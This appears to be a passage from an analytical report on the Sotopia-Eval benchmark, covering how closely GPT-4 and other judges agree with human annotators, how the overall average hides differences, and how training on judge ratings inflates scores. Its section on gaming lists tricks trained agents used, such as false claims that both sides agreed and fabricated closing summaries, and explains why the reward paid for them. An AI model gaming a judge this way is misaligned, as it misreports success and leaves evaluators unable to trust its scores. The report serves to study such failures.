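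One possible explanation is that the last column lists the dimensions in a different order from the others, but this is a guess. Until someone can reproduce the column, it's safer to use the kappas.

### GPT-4's leniency

GPT-4's scores can correlate well with the annotators' scores even if GPT-4 is more lenient, so we also need to compare the scores themselves. More than 74% of GPT-4's scores were within a standard deviation of the annotators' average. When GPT-4 disagreed with the annotators, its score was more often too high than too low.

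The next table compares average scores for three of the models that played characters. Each cell lists GPT-4's score as judge, then the annotators' score.

| Dimension | GPT-4 as agent | GPT-3.5 as agent | Llama-2-70b-chat as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 7.62 / 7.30 | 6.45 / 5.19 | 5.38 / 4.27 |
| Believability | 9.28 / 7.63 | 9.15 / 6.80 | 8.10 / 4.28 |
| Knowledge | 3.73 / 3.11 | 3.40 / 2.45 | 3.11 / 1.78 |
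| Relationship | 1.94 / 1.86 | 1.23 / 1.32 | 0.91 / 0.96 |
| Material benefit | 0.81 / 0.42 | 0.46 / 0.27 | 0.40 / 0.12 |
| Secret keeping | −0.14 / −0.27 | −0.08 / −0.18 | −0.14 / −0.37 |
| Social rules | −0.07 / −0.36 | −0.08 / −0.59 | −0.11 / −0.67 |

The judge's average is higher than the annotators' in 19 of the 21 cells. GPT-4 scored all of the original runs, while the annotators scored a much smaller set that left out MPT-30b-chat. If anything, this probably makes the judge look less lenient than it was. MPT was the weakest model, and weak partners lower an agent's scores, so the episodes with MPT should have lowered the judge's averages.

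The biggest gap is for Llama-2's believability, which GPT-4 scored at 8.10 and the annotators at 4.28. Llama-2 was only slightly less believable than GPT-4 by GPT-4's scores (8.10 against 9.28), but much less believable by the annotators' scores (4.28 against 7.63). Zhou and colleagues' reading of the episodes seems to support the annotators. They write that Llama-2 often struggled to stay in character, move the conversation forward and respond to its partner.

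The judge's leniency also made the gaps in believability between models smaller, because it raised the weakest model's score the most. The gap in goal completion was smaller too. GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 1.17 points in the judge's scores and by 2.11 in the annotators', though both ranked the three models in the same order.

GPT-4's average relationship scores were within 0.1 of the annotators' averages, even though individual annotators agreed least on this dimension. The annotators' differences probably cancelled out over many episodes.

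On average, the annotators took off five to seven times as many points as GPT-4 for breaking social rules, and about two to three times as many for revealing secrets. These deductions were small on an 11-point scale. In a more detailed check, Zhou and colleagues treated the annotators' lower and higher scores for each case as a range, grouped similar ranges and compared each group with GPT-4's average for the same cases.

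On five dimensions, GPT-4's average scores were usually within the range of human scores or close to it. On secret keeping and social rules, they were often much higher. The best score on these two scales is 0, so GPT-4 could score above the range only if both annotators had taken points off. In those cases, GPT-4 either missed a problem that both annotators saw or treated it as less serious than they did.

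A judge's score falling within the range of human scores is weaker evidence of agreement. If one annotator gives a relationship score of 0 and the other gives a 4, almost any reasonable score from the judge will fall between them. So a judge can pass this test quite easily on dimensions where people disagree.

GPT-4's leniency as a judge changes how it compares with people on social rules in Sotopia-hard. By its own scoring, GPT-4 lost no points when it played with people, while the people who played with it averaged −0.60. Human annotators gave GPT-4 an average of −0.38 and those people −0.70. They gave people who played with other people an average of −0.45, only slightly worse than GPT-4.

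GPT-4 was scoring its own behaviour here, which might have inflated the scores. But its scores for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 were also too high, so a bias towards its own behaviour can't be the whole explanation.

The judge sometimes gave lower scores than the annotators did. For goal completion in the same episodes, its average score for GPT-4 was 4.85, while theirs was 5.25. In both sets of scores, people who played with GPT-4 did significantly better than GPT-4. People who played with other people also scored higher than GPT-4, but the difference was significant only in the judge's scores.

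### More detailed instructions

When Zhou and colleagues added descriptions for each part of a scale to the judge's instructions, none of the correlations improved by more than 0.01. Goal completion stayed at 0.71 and knowledge at 0.33, while relationship rose from 0.56 to 0.57. Material benefit fell from 0.62 to 0.57, believability from 0.45 to 0.35, and secret keeping from 0.22 to 0.03.

For social rules, Zhou and colleagues report that the correlation changed from 0.33 to −0.59. They describe the overall result as slightly worse, if anything, which doesn't fit such a large fall. A correlation of −0.59 would mean the judge tended to give lower scores to the agents that the annotators scored higher.

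A correlation of −0.59 is also hard to reconcile with how rarely the judge found violations. In the example with 100 agents, the lowest possible correlation is −0.02, because both raters gave nearly everyone a 0. If two raters penalized equal shares of the agents by a fixed amount, with no overlap, each would have to penalize about 37% of them to reach −0.59. Since the smallest penalty is 1 point, the judge's average would then be −0.37 or lower, compared with about −0.1 in the original runs.

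The new descriptions may have made GPT-4 far harsher on social rules, or the test may have used a small and unusual set of episodes. The number could also be a misprint. Elsewhere in the paper, −0.59 is the annotators' average social rules score for GPT-3.5, though the match may be a coincidence. We can't tell without the raw scores, so this figure isn't good evidence that detailed instructions backfire.

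### Judges since 2023

Researchers have since moved to other judges but have rarely published new agreement figures for each dimension. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* and *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* both focus on goal completion and the overall score. In the 2023 results, GPT-4 agreed with human scores most closely on goal completion, but the overall score also includes the dimensions where agreement was weakest.

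The clearest recent figures come from *Sotopia-RL*, a 2025 study on training models for social tasks, which used GPT-4o as the judge. *Sotopia-RL* chose 28 conversations for each training method, two from each of the 14 hard scenarios. Four annotators from the research team first scored five practice conversations separately, then met to settle their differences. Two of the four then scored each chosen conversation without knowing which method had trained the agent.

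The annotators' instructions explained all seven dimensions, but the study reports human scores only for goal completion. The correlation between the judge, GPT-4o, and the annotators was 0.674, 0.754 or 0.866, depending on the method. These figures are similar to or somewhat higher than GPT-4's 0.71 in 2023. The differences may be due to chance, because with 28 conversations a measured correlation of 0.674 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.40 to 0.84. GPT-4o's average scores were also 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than the annotators', which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that judges overrate models trained for social interaction.

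*Sotopia-RL* also reports how closely people agreed with each other, which the 2023 study does not, although for a different task. In 20 episodes, four annotators and GPT-4o rated how much each thing an agent said contributed to the outcome. The correlations between pairs of annotators averaged 0.82, and GPT-4o's correlations with the four annotators averaged 0.71. GPT-4o therefore agreed with the annotators a little less closely than they agreed with each other, but we can't assume the same for scores of whole episodes.

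The same study had five judges score the same three trained models. For one model on Sotopia-hard, the average goal score ranged from 6.06 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 7.19 with Qwen2.5-72B. All five judges ranked the models in the same order, so rankings seem more robust than scores. But the judges could agree with each other and still disagree with people, because all five could miss the same thing.

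Believability may now have the same problem as secret keeping. Across ten versions of a model in *Sotopia-RL*, GPT-4o's average believability score on the hard tasks ranged only from 8.81 to 9.01. The versions may have been about equally convincing. But GPT-4 gave Llama-2 an 8.10 when annotators gave it a 4.28, so without human scores we can't be sure that people would find a model believable just because a judge gave it a 9.

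*E2SIM* (2026) has an even clearer example of scores that don't vary. It simulates the daily lives of ten characters over 60 days and uses an adapted version of Sotopia-Eval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In four of its five simulations, all ten characters got the same relationship score, either 0 or 1. GPT-4.1 scored all ten characters at once, which may have made identical scores more likely. No correlation with human scores could be calculated within any of those four simulations.

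In *AURA* (2026), a study of agents that try to work out people's unstated needs, a judge scored 36 simulated conversations on the seven dimensions. The average for social rules was −2.13, far below the averages of around −0.1 that GPT-4 gave in 2023. The agents may have behaved badly, or the judge may have been much stricter than GPT-4. We can't use the study's human ratings to tell which explanation is right, because the raters compared pairs of written responses on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, without seeing what was happening in the simulation.

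## What the overall average hides

Papers that use Sotopia-Eval often reduce an agent's seven scores to one overall score, which is a plain average:

overall = (goal completion + believability + knowledge + relationship + material benefit + secret keeping + social rules) / 7

Donovan, who talked his friend into watching a comedy film, scored 9, 9, 2, 3, −1, 0 and 0 on these dimensions. They add up to 22, and dividing by seven gives an overall score of 3.14. The highest possible score is only 5.71, so even a conversation that went this well gets a score that looks low. An agent that is completely believable and achieves nothing gets 10/7, or 1.43.

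### Where the gap between models comes from

Zhou and colleagues published each model's average score on all seven dimensions in their 2023 study, so we can work out the overall scores: 3.31 for GPT-4, 2.93 for GPT-3.5, 2.52 for Llama-2-70b-chat and 1.87 for MPT-30b-chat. The table breaks down the 1.44-point gap between GPT-4 and MPT by dimension.

| Dimension | GPT-4 | MPT | Difference | Effect on overall score | Share of gap |
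|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 7.62 | 4.10 | 3.52 | 0.50 | 35% |
| Believability | 9.28 | 6.17 | 3.11 | 0.44 | 31% |
| Knowledge | 3.73 | 2.11 | 1.62 | 0.23 | 16% |
| Relationship | 1.94 | 0.58 | 1.36 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Material benefit | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 5% |
| Secret keeping | −0.14 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.01 | −1% |
| Social rules | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0% |

Goal completion and believability account for about two-thirds of the gap. Secret keeping and social rules together account for almost none of it, so removing them from Sotopia-Eval would not change how the overall score ranks these four models.

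How the gap divides among the dimensions also depends on who gives the scores. Human annotators didn't score MPT, but they put Llama-2 1.33 points behind GPT-4 overall, compared with 0.79 in the judge's scores. Believability makes up 21% of the gap in the judge's scores and 36% in the annotators', where it is the largest part. Goal completion makes up 41% and 33%, respectively. The judge's generous believability scores for Llama-2 raise its overall score, but the overall score doesn't show that believability is the source.

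### Equal weights and unequal influence

Each dimension has a weight of one-seventh, which sounds as though each should matter equally. The scales cover different ranges, but this turns out not to matter for rankings. Every scale is 10 points wide, so if we convert each one to run from 0 to 1, we get:

rescaled overall = (overall + 30/7) / 10

GPT-4's 3.31 becomes 0.76 and MPT's 1.87 becomes 0.62. Every gap shrinks to a tenth of its size and the order stays the same.

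A dimension on which every model gets nearly the same score can do little to distinguish the models, whatever its weight. The four models' averages span 3.52 points on the goal scale, but only 0.07 points on the secret-keeping scale and 0.04 points on the social rules scale.

Revealing a critical secret can lower an agent's secret-keeping score by 10 points, which lowers its overall score for that episode by 1.43, the same drop as going from complete success on the goal to none. But leaks are rare. If an agent reveals a critical secret in one episode out of every 100, its average secret-keeping score falls by 0.10 and its average overall score by 0.014. Papers usually print the overall score to two decimal places, so a leak that would be disastrous for the character would change the printed score by about 0.01.

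### What success can make up for

In an average, a high score on one dimension can cancel out a low score on another. Statisticians who build composite indices call this compensation. In Sotopia-Eval, a point gained on any dimension makes up for a point lost on any other. An agent that fully achieves its goal but reveals a critical secret (10 and −10) gets the same overall score as an agent that does neither (0 and 0), if their other scores match.

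An agent can even get a higher average by behaving badly. Suppose Zane knows that his phones are fakes and sells one to Giselle for his target price of $610. A judge might give him 10 for his goal, 2 for material benefit and −8 for social rules, which adds up to 4. If Giselle doesn't find out, their relationship needn't suffer. An honest Zane who fails to make a sale gets 0 on all three. If the other four scores are equal, the dishonest Zane's average across the seven dimensions is higher by 4/7, or about 0.57 points.

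When an agent makes a sale through fraud, the sale raises two of the scores in the overall average, goal completion and material benefit, while the fraud lowers only one, social rules. The penalty for cheating is therefore weakest in tasks about money, where an agent probably has the most to gain from it.

It is reasonable for a high score on one dimension to offset some loss on another. Most people would think Donovan's boba tea was worth losing a point, but few would let success offset a felony at the same rate. Zhou and colleagues describe keeping secrets and following rules as a baseline for agents, which suggests that success shouldn't make up for a serious breach, as it can in the overall average.

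### How the average shrinks a difference

The overall score is the average of seven dimensions, so a difference on one dimension is only a seventh as large in the overall score, and smaller still if opposite differences on other dimensions offset it. On Sotopia-hard, people playing with other people scored 1.30 points higher than GPT-4 on goal completion (6.15 against 4.85), which by itself would raise the overall score by 0.19. But the people also scored slightly lower on believability, knowledge, social rules and material benefit, and slightly higher on relationship. Together, these smaller differences took 0.35 points off their total before dividing by seven, so their overall lead was only 0.14 (2.72 against 2.59).

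Of the differences, only the 1.30-point lead on goal completion was statistically significant. A reader who saw only the overall scores would probably conclude that people and GPT-4 were about equally good at these tasks.

People who played with GPT-4 led it by 1.10 points on goal completion, but their score of −0.60 on social rules cancelled out more than half of that. Their overall lead was 0.09. They scored slightly lower than people with human partners according to the judge, but slightly higher according to the annotators, 2.49 to 2.40. These gaps are too small for the order of the two groups to mean much.

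If a paper reports the goal score and the overall score, we can recover the total of the other six:

total of the other six = 7 × overall − goal completion

This is useful because several training papers report little else. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* trains Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to reason before it speaks. The paper compares four versions, each limited to one mode of reasoning. In mode 1, the model replies at once. In mode 2, it first reasons about its partner's intentions and its own speaking style. Mode 3 adds the history, the goal and a strategy, and in mode 4 the model simulates how several strategies would play out. The first two score columns below are the paper's results on Sotopia-hard, and the last column is calculated from them.

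| Reasoning mode | Goal completion | Overall | Total of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.08 | 3.40 | 16.72 |
| 2 | 7.28 | 2.80 | 12.32 |
| 3 | 7.43 | 3.12 | 14.41 |
| 4 | 7.62 | 3.31 | 15.55 |

Mode 1 has the best overall score, although the paper describes performance as improving from mode 1 to mode 4. Goal completion does improve in that order, but between mode 1 and mode 2 the goal score rose by only 0.20 while the other six scores fell by a total of 4.40.

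A fall of that size could mean that the agent got about 0.7 points worse on all six dimensions. It could also mean that the agent started to reveal critical secrets in 44% of episodes and was otherwise unchanged. These would be very different problems, and the two published scores fit both. (Rounding can't explain the fall, since it could shift each total by only about 0.04.)

*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* contains a similar case. When the researchers removed the part of the training reward that measured progress towards the goal, goal completion fell from 7.63 to 7.21, while relationship hardly moved, from 3.40 to 3.39. The overall score, an average of seven dimensions, fell from 3.69 to 3.30, a combined loss of 2.73 points across the seven. Goal completion and relationship account for 0.43 of that. The remaining 2.30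 points, or 84% of the loss, came from the five dimensions that the results table leaves out.

The overall score and the goal score can also disagree about which model is better. *Adaptive Social Learning* reports that when models played both characters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on goal completion (8.29 to 8.19) but lost to it overall (3.71 to 3.76). Both differences are small and may not mean much, but readers would miss the disagreement if a paper reported only one of the scores.

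### Different versions of the overall score

An "overall score" can mean slightly different things in different papers. One difference is in its limits. With the original ranges, the best possible total is 10 + 10 + 10 + 5 + 5 + 0 + 0 = 40, and the worst is 0 + 0 + 0 − 5 − 5 − 10 − 10 = −30. The overall score is the average of the seven dimensions, so it runs from −30/7 to 40/7, or about −4.29 to 5.71.

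*SOTOPIA-Ω* and *Adaptive Social Learning* both give the range of the overall average as −25/7 to 45/7 (about −3.57 to 6.43), which follows from listing material benefit as 0 to 10 instead of −5 to 5. *SOTOPIA-Ω* appeared first, so the mistake may have spread from it to the other paper.

If the mistake is only in the write-up, it misleads only readers who convert the scores to percentages. GPT-4's score of 3.31 is 76% of the way up the original scale but 69% of the way up the other one.

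If the judge did score material benefit from 0 to 10, the results aren't comparable with the original ones. A judge that treated 0 as "no gain" would probably give Donovan a 0 instead of his −1, which would raise his overall score from 3.14 to 3.29. A judge that treated 5 as "no gain or loss" would give him a 4, which would raise it to 3.86. In the second case, every agent's overall score would rise by 0.71 points, half the distance between GPT-4 and MPT.

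The second difference is whose scores go into the average. *SOTOPIA-Ω* defines the overall score as an average over both agents in the conversation. It follows this definition in self-play, where the same model plays both characters, but leaves out the partner's scores when the partner is GPT-3.5.

Self-play and play with a fixed partner reward different skills. If Giselle talks Zane down by another $50, she gains $50 and he loses $50. In self-play, her gain and his loss roughly cancel out, so hard bargaining doesn't raise the score, but a deal that suits both sides does. With a fixed partner whose scores don't count, only Giselle's gain affects the result. Averaging over both agents also hides one-sided results, because goal scores of 10 and 4 have the same average as two 7s. The main trained model in *SOTOPIA-Ω* scored 4.11 overall in self-play and 3.67 with GPT-3.5 as its partner, but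 the gap doesn't only reflect how much a weaker partner held it back.

The same paper's comparison with GPT-4 has another problem. In its results for conversations with GPT-3.5, *SOTOPIA-Ω* lists GPT-4 at 7.62 for goal completion and 3.31 overall. These are exactly the scores from the 2023 study, which averaged them over four different partners, including the much weaker MPT. If *SOTOPIA-Ω* copied them, as seems likely, GPT-4 and the trained model were scored with different sets of partners.

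Some papers average the overall score with other scores. The main results table in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs* ends with a column labelled "AVG", which matches the mean of the goal and overall scores on the full set of tasks and the same two scores on Sotopia-hard. Goal completion is already part of the overall score, so it counts twice. Its weight is 1/2 + 1/14, or 57%, and each of the other six dimensions gets 7%. The hard tasks probably count twice as well. If they are 70 of the 450 tasks in the full set, as in other papers, they make up 16% of the tasks but 58% of the final score.

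### Other ways to combine the scores

Several other formulas could address the problems of unequal influence and compensation. The table applies each one to the four models from 2023. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 | MPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.31 | 2.93 | 2.52 | 1.87 |
| Average after standardising | 0.95 | 0.44 | −0.55 | −0.83 |
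| Geometric mean after shifting | 8.29 | 7.86 | 7.43 | 6.63 |

The order is the same in every row, but these models are an easy test. GPT-3.5 beat Llama-2 on all seven dimensions, so no set of positive weights could put Llama-2 ahead. MPT beat Llama-2 only on secret keeping and social rules, by 0.07 and 0.02 points, so to put MPT ahead we would have to give each of those two dimensions about 52 times the weight of each of the other five. For models that are closer together, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the choice of method could easily change the order.

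**Standardising** is the usual way to give each measure a similar influence. For each dimension, we subtract the average across the models from each model's score and divide by the standard deviation. A score of 1 then means one standard deviation better than the average model, whether the dimension is goal completion or social rules. Ideally we would use the standard deviation across individual episodes, but Zhou and colleagues don't report it, so the figures here use the standard deviation of the four models' averages.

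Standardising the scores before averaging them gives a worse result than the plain average. The models' scores for social rules are so close together that a difference of 0.01 points there counts as much as 0.88 points on goal completion. Similarly, MPT's 0.07-point lead over Llama-2 on secret keeping counts more than twice as much as Llama-2's 1.28-point lead on goal completion, which is why Llama-2 drops so close to MPT in the table.

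Differences of 0.01 or even 0.07 on these scales may well be noise. Secret keeping and social rules are also among the dimensions on which the judge agreed least with human annotators, so standardising gives more weight to some of the least reliable scores. It also makes each model's score depend on the others in the comparison. If we leave out MPT, GPT-3.5's standardised score falls from 0.44 to 0.21, even though its raw scores are the same.

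A geometric mean multiplies the seven scores together and takes the seventh root, so a very low score on one dimension sharply lowers the result. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010 so that a country could no longer fully offset poor health or education with a high income. Since a geometric mean doesn't work with negative numbers, and a single zero makes the result zero, we first have to shift each Sotopia scale to run from 1 to 11.

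The geometric mean doesn't fix the tie between the agent that betrays a secret to reach its goal and the agent that does neither. After both scales are shifted to run from 1 to 11, the first agent has 11 for its goal and 1 for secret keeping, and the second has 1 and 11, so both products are 11. An agent with a 5 for its goal and a −5 for secret keeping beats them both, because its shifted scores are 6 and 6, and their product is 36. The geometric mean favours this agent for having balanced scores, but we don't really want agents to balance reaching their goals against keeping secrets.

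A geometric mean also gives too much weight to the wrong failures. It is most sensitive to low scores, and scores for knowledge are usually low, while scores for secret keeping are usually near the top. If Donovan's score for knowledge fell from 2 to 0, his geometric mean would fall by 1.12. If his score for secret keeping fell by the same 2 points, it would fall by only 0.22. Failing to learn anything from a chat about a film would therefore lower his average about five times as much as letting slip part of his secret. Switching to a geometric mean also raises knowledge's share of the gap between GPT-4 and MPT from 16% to 27% (measured in logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition).

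**A minimum score** for secret keeping and social rules deals with compensation more directly. An agent that fell below the minimum on either would fail, however well it did elsewhere. This breaks the tie the way most people would want, since the agent that revealed a critical secret fails and the one that achieved nothing passes.

When the rule is applied to averages, though, the result depends heavily on who does the scoring. With a minimum of −0.5, all four models pass by the judge's scores. By the annotators' scores, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 fail on social rules, with −0.59 and −0.67, and GPT-4 passes with −0.36.

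An average also doesn't show whether an agent had many small lapses or a few terrible ones. GPT-4's −0.14 for secret keeping could come from minor slips that each lost 1 point in 14% of episodes, or from complete betrayals that each lost 10 points in 1.4% of them. A better approach is to apply the minimum to each episode and report how many episodes fall below it. The minimum should be low enough that haggling after being offered a pizza doesn't count as a failure. The count would still depend on the judge noticing leaks and broken rules, which was GPT-4's weak point in 2023.

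A profile avoids this problem by reporting all seven scores separately. For the 2023 models, it shows that GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on everything except secret keeping, where GPT-4 trailed by only 0.06 points. It would also have shown which scores accounted for the missing 4.40 points when Qwen2.5-7B switched from mode 1 to mode 2.

Reporting seven separate scores gives researchers seven chances to find a difference that isn't there. If two agents are identical and we test each dimension at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30%, assuming the tests are independent. Researchers can limit this by deciding in advance which dimension matters most for their question and treating the rest as checks for side effects. Readers of separate scores must also decide how much a leaked secret matters compared with a better price for a phone. The overall average already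 includes such a judgment, because it counts a point on every dimension equally, but readers are much less likely to notice it.

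## Scores of models trained on the judge's ratings

Researchers use judges' scores to train models as well as to test them. Training reinforces whatever earned a high score, including behaviour that the judge mistook for progress. A judge that is accurate on ordinary conversations may therefore become less reliable when it scores models trained on its ratings. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it.

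Goal completion is the most exposed dimension. Researchers usually train on it, partly because it is where GPT-4's scores matched human scores best.

### The gap in SOTOPIA-π

In 2024, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings to train Mistral-7B. GPT-4 wrote new tasks, and models played each task with ten pairs of characters. GPT-4 then scored the conversations for goal completion, and the researchers trained Mistral to imitate the high-scoring conversations. One of the three trained versions learned first from GPT-4's conversations and then from its own.

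GPT-4 wrote the tasks, supplied many of the examples, selected them and also judged the final tests. To check its scores, annotators scored each model's 28 conversations with GPT-3.5, two from each of the 14 hard scenarios. The table shows average scores for goal completion and the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the annotators' scores.

| Agent | GPT-4's score | Annotators' score | Gap | Correlation |
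|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 0.13 | not reported |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on its own conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on GPT-4's | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on both | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |

The Mistral model trained on both trailed GPT-4 by 0.18 points when GPT-4 did the scoring and by 0.96 when the annotators did. GPT-4 already scored Mistral 0.36 points higher than the annotators did before any training, and that gap roughly quadrupled to 1.42 afterwards.

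The judge also got a ranking wrong. It scored the version trained only on GPT-4's conversations 0.61 points above GPT-3.5, while the annotators scored it 0.53 points below.

Most of the extra leniency appeared when Mistral learned from GPT-4's conversations. That step raised the score GPT-4 gave the model by 1.57 points, but the annotators' score rose by only 0.66. Further training on the model's own conversations raised the two scores by 0.89 and 0.74, so the annotators confirmed most of the second gain. The gap may have arisen because a small model learns to sound like a skilled negotiator before it learns to negotiate. It is less likely that GPT-4 simply preferred its own style, because the gap was much smaller when GPT-4 itself was the agent.

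The falling correlation may be a worse problem than the gap. If a judge's scores are always 1.4 points too high, we can subtract 1.4. But a correlation of 0.58 means that GPT-4's scores explain only about a third of the variation in the annotators' scores, so they were also a less reliable guide to which of the trained model's conversations had gone well. By a rough test, the drop from the 0.86 for GPT-4's own conversations is probably too large to be chance, but the drop from the 0.76 for untrained Mistral's could be chance.

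The other comparisons are uncertain too. The 0.96-point difference between GPT-4 and the trained model in the annotators' ratings wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.213). The sample may also have favoured the trained model. On a larger set of 140 hard episodes, which only GPT-4 scored, the trained model averaged 5.34 and GPT-4 averaged 5.92.

Wang and colleagues discarded about 20% of the human annotations because two annotators strongly disagreed, for example by more than 5 points on goal completion, and collected new ones. This probably removed some careless scores. It may also have removed conversations in which it was unclear whether the agent had reached its goal, and a judge could be easiest to fool in those. The person doing the filtering didn't know which model had played which character, so deliberate favouritism is unlikely.

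### The other six dimensions

Training on goal completion also changed scores that it didn't target. The next table compares untrained Mistral with the version trained on both kinds of conversation. The p-values are for the annotators' scores. Each is the chance of a difference at least this large if training had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

| Dimension | Change in GPT-4's score | Change in annotators' score | p-value |
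|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | +2.46 | +1.40 | 0.059 |
| Believability | +0.96 | +2.05 | 0.019 |
| Relationship | +1.36 | +1.91 | below 0.001 |
| Knowledge | +0.68 | −0.14 | 0.568 |
| Material benefit | +0.54 | +0.09 | 0.703 |
| Secret keeping | +0.18 | 0.00 | none |
| Social rules | +0.28 | +1.11 | 0.004 |
| Overall score | +0.92 | +0.91 | below 0.001 |

Human raters saw significant improvements in believability, relationship and social rules, but no significant change in knowledge or material benefit. They found no leaked secrets from either model, so there was no variation in secret keeping to test. Goal completion, which the training was meant to improve, increased, but the increase narrowly missed significance.

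The two overall scores rose by almost the same amount, 0.92 and 0.91, but GPT-4 overstated the gain in goal completion by about a point and understated the gains in believability and social rules by about as much. The average alone would therefore make GPT-4's measurement of the effect of training look almost perfect.

GPT-4 understated the improvements mainly because it had scored the untrained model's bad behaviour too generously. It gave untrained Mistral 8.25 for believability, while the annotators gave it 5.25. After training, the scores were closer, at 9.21 and 7.30. The gap on social rules also shrank, from 1.11 points to 0.28. Training on one dimension can therefore make the judge's average score more accurate on another, because the model stops making mistakes that the judge doesn't penalise. On knowledge, however, the gap grew from 1.52 to 2.34.

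A small test of harmful behaviour suggests that intermediate versions need checking as well. In one task, a character's goal is to injure someone they dislike, so full marks for goal completion would require injuring that person. Wang and colleagues labelled nine examples per model by hand. The intermediate version, trained only on GPT-4's conversations, expressed an intention to injure in all nine and used 7.5 toxic words on average, compared with 3.6 for untrained Mistral. The version trained on both sets of conversations expressed that intention in 44% of examples, the same as GPT-4, and used 0.9 toxic words. In the 28 annotated conversations, GPT-4 gave the intermediate version the maximum score of 0 for social rules, while people gave it −0.61.

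### How agents gamed the goal score

The gap in *SOTOPIA-π* shows that something misled the judge, but not what. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, the 2025 study that trained small models to choose how much to reason, gives examples. It lists six ways in which agents gamed the goal score during the experiments:

- unnatural text such as "##100% GOAL completion##"
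- repeated phrases such as "task completed"
- praise for the conversation, including claims that both sides had reached their goals
- a bare statement that the agent's goal was fully achieved
- an opening claim that the two sides already agreed, before they had discussed anything
- a closing summary of an agreement that they never made

A person would notice the first of these immediately. The false summary is harder to catch, because someone has to reread the conversation to check whether the other side ever agreed.

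The training method helps to explain why such claims paid off. A judge scored goal completion from 0 to 10 before and after each reply, and the study turned the change into a reward between 0 and 1:

scaled change = (after − before) / (10 − before) if the score rose

scaled change = (after − before) / before if the score fell

reward = (scaled change + 1) / 2

Suppose an agent's score is 4. A useful offer that raises it to 7 has a scaled change of 3/6, so the reward is 0.75. If the agent instead announces that both sides have agreed, and the judge accepts the claim and gives a 10, the reward is 1. The judge also scored each reply before the partner could answer or object to it. Its prompt included an instruction to analyse how far each agent had achieved its goals, but none to ignore unsupported claims.

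The study doesn't report how often the tricks appeared or which versions of the model used them. It describes several precautions. One was to use Qwen2.5-72B as the judge for training and GPT-4o for testing, partly to save money and partly to stop the agent from adapting to the quirks of the model that gave the final scores.

As another precaution, the researchers penalised long replies, because early versions wrote more without using better strategies. A reply of up to 175 tokens (words or pieces of words) kept its full reward, one of 250 kept half, and one of 325 or more got nothing. When the researchers removed the penalty from their main method, the average number of tokens per turn, including reasoning, rose from 647 to 1,617, and the goal score on Sotopia-hard fell from 7.85 to 7.56. With a more standard training method, removing the penalty raised the score from 7.44 to 7.56, so these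 results don't show whether GPT-4o favoured long replies.

Three annotators compared the trained model's conversations with those of three other models, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model on goal completion, relationship and material benefit, and pairs of annotators agreed 73% of the time. The researchers also checked the final model for the six tricks and found none.

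This makes crude gaming unlikely, but a checklist of known tricks can easily miss new ones. The comparisons also can't show whether the judge's scores were too high. Two of the three other models came from the same training project, and one of those two was trained with the same reward, so all the scores could have been inflated while people still preferred the best model.

One of the study's own examples of good behaviour shows how hard it can be to decide which invented details are acceptable. Samuel, a software developer, wants to help his friend Ethan, a chef who can't pay his bills. The trained agent, playing Samuel, tells Ethan, "I have a few connections in the catering industry", and offers to introduce him to a local chef as a mentor. Samuel's profile mentions no such contacts. A role-player has to invent some details, and many people would accept these. But the agent furthered its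 goal by claiming to have something useful, and a judge has no way to check the claim.

The study tested its models, without further training, on NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games in which profits determine the result. These games provide better evidence that the training taught real skills, because an agent can't raise its profit by announcing that it has succeeded. In a buying and selling game, the average profit of the Qwen2.5-7B version rose from 11.90 before training to 17.94 after it, and its win rate rose from 38.1% to 54.6%. This supports the claim that it learned to bargain, but the games don't test whether it also became better at comforting a friend.

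### Checks with other judges and partners

*Sotopia-RL* argues most directly that its scores weren't gamed. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B first to imitate conversations by GPT-4o, then with rewards based on GPT-4o's ratings of individual remarks. GPT-4o was also the main judge in the tests, so there was an obvious risk that the model had learned to produce whatever GPT-4o rates highly.

The researchers consider gains to be gaming if they depend on a particular judge or partner, or disappear when people are involved. They therefore repeated the tests with five judges, keeping the partner the same, and with five partners, keeping GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows how much the second stage of training raised goal completion on Sotopia-hard.

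| Model | Gain with this model as judge | Gain with this model as partner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4 | 1.49 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.29 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after the first stage | not tested | 0.99 |

The gain was at least 0.86 points under all five judges, and GPT-4o's was only the third largest. This is good evidence that the model did not merely learn to exploit quirks specific to GPT-4o, because we would then expect much smaller gains under the other judges.

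Using five judges can't rule out a weakness that they all share. Suppose an agent learns to announce that both sides have reached their goals, and all five judges add a point for this. The agent's scores would rise even though it had achieved nothing more. Changing the partner wouldn't expose the mistake either, because GPT-4o would still score every conversation.

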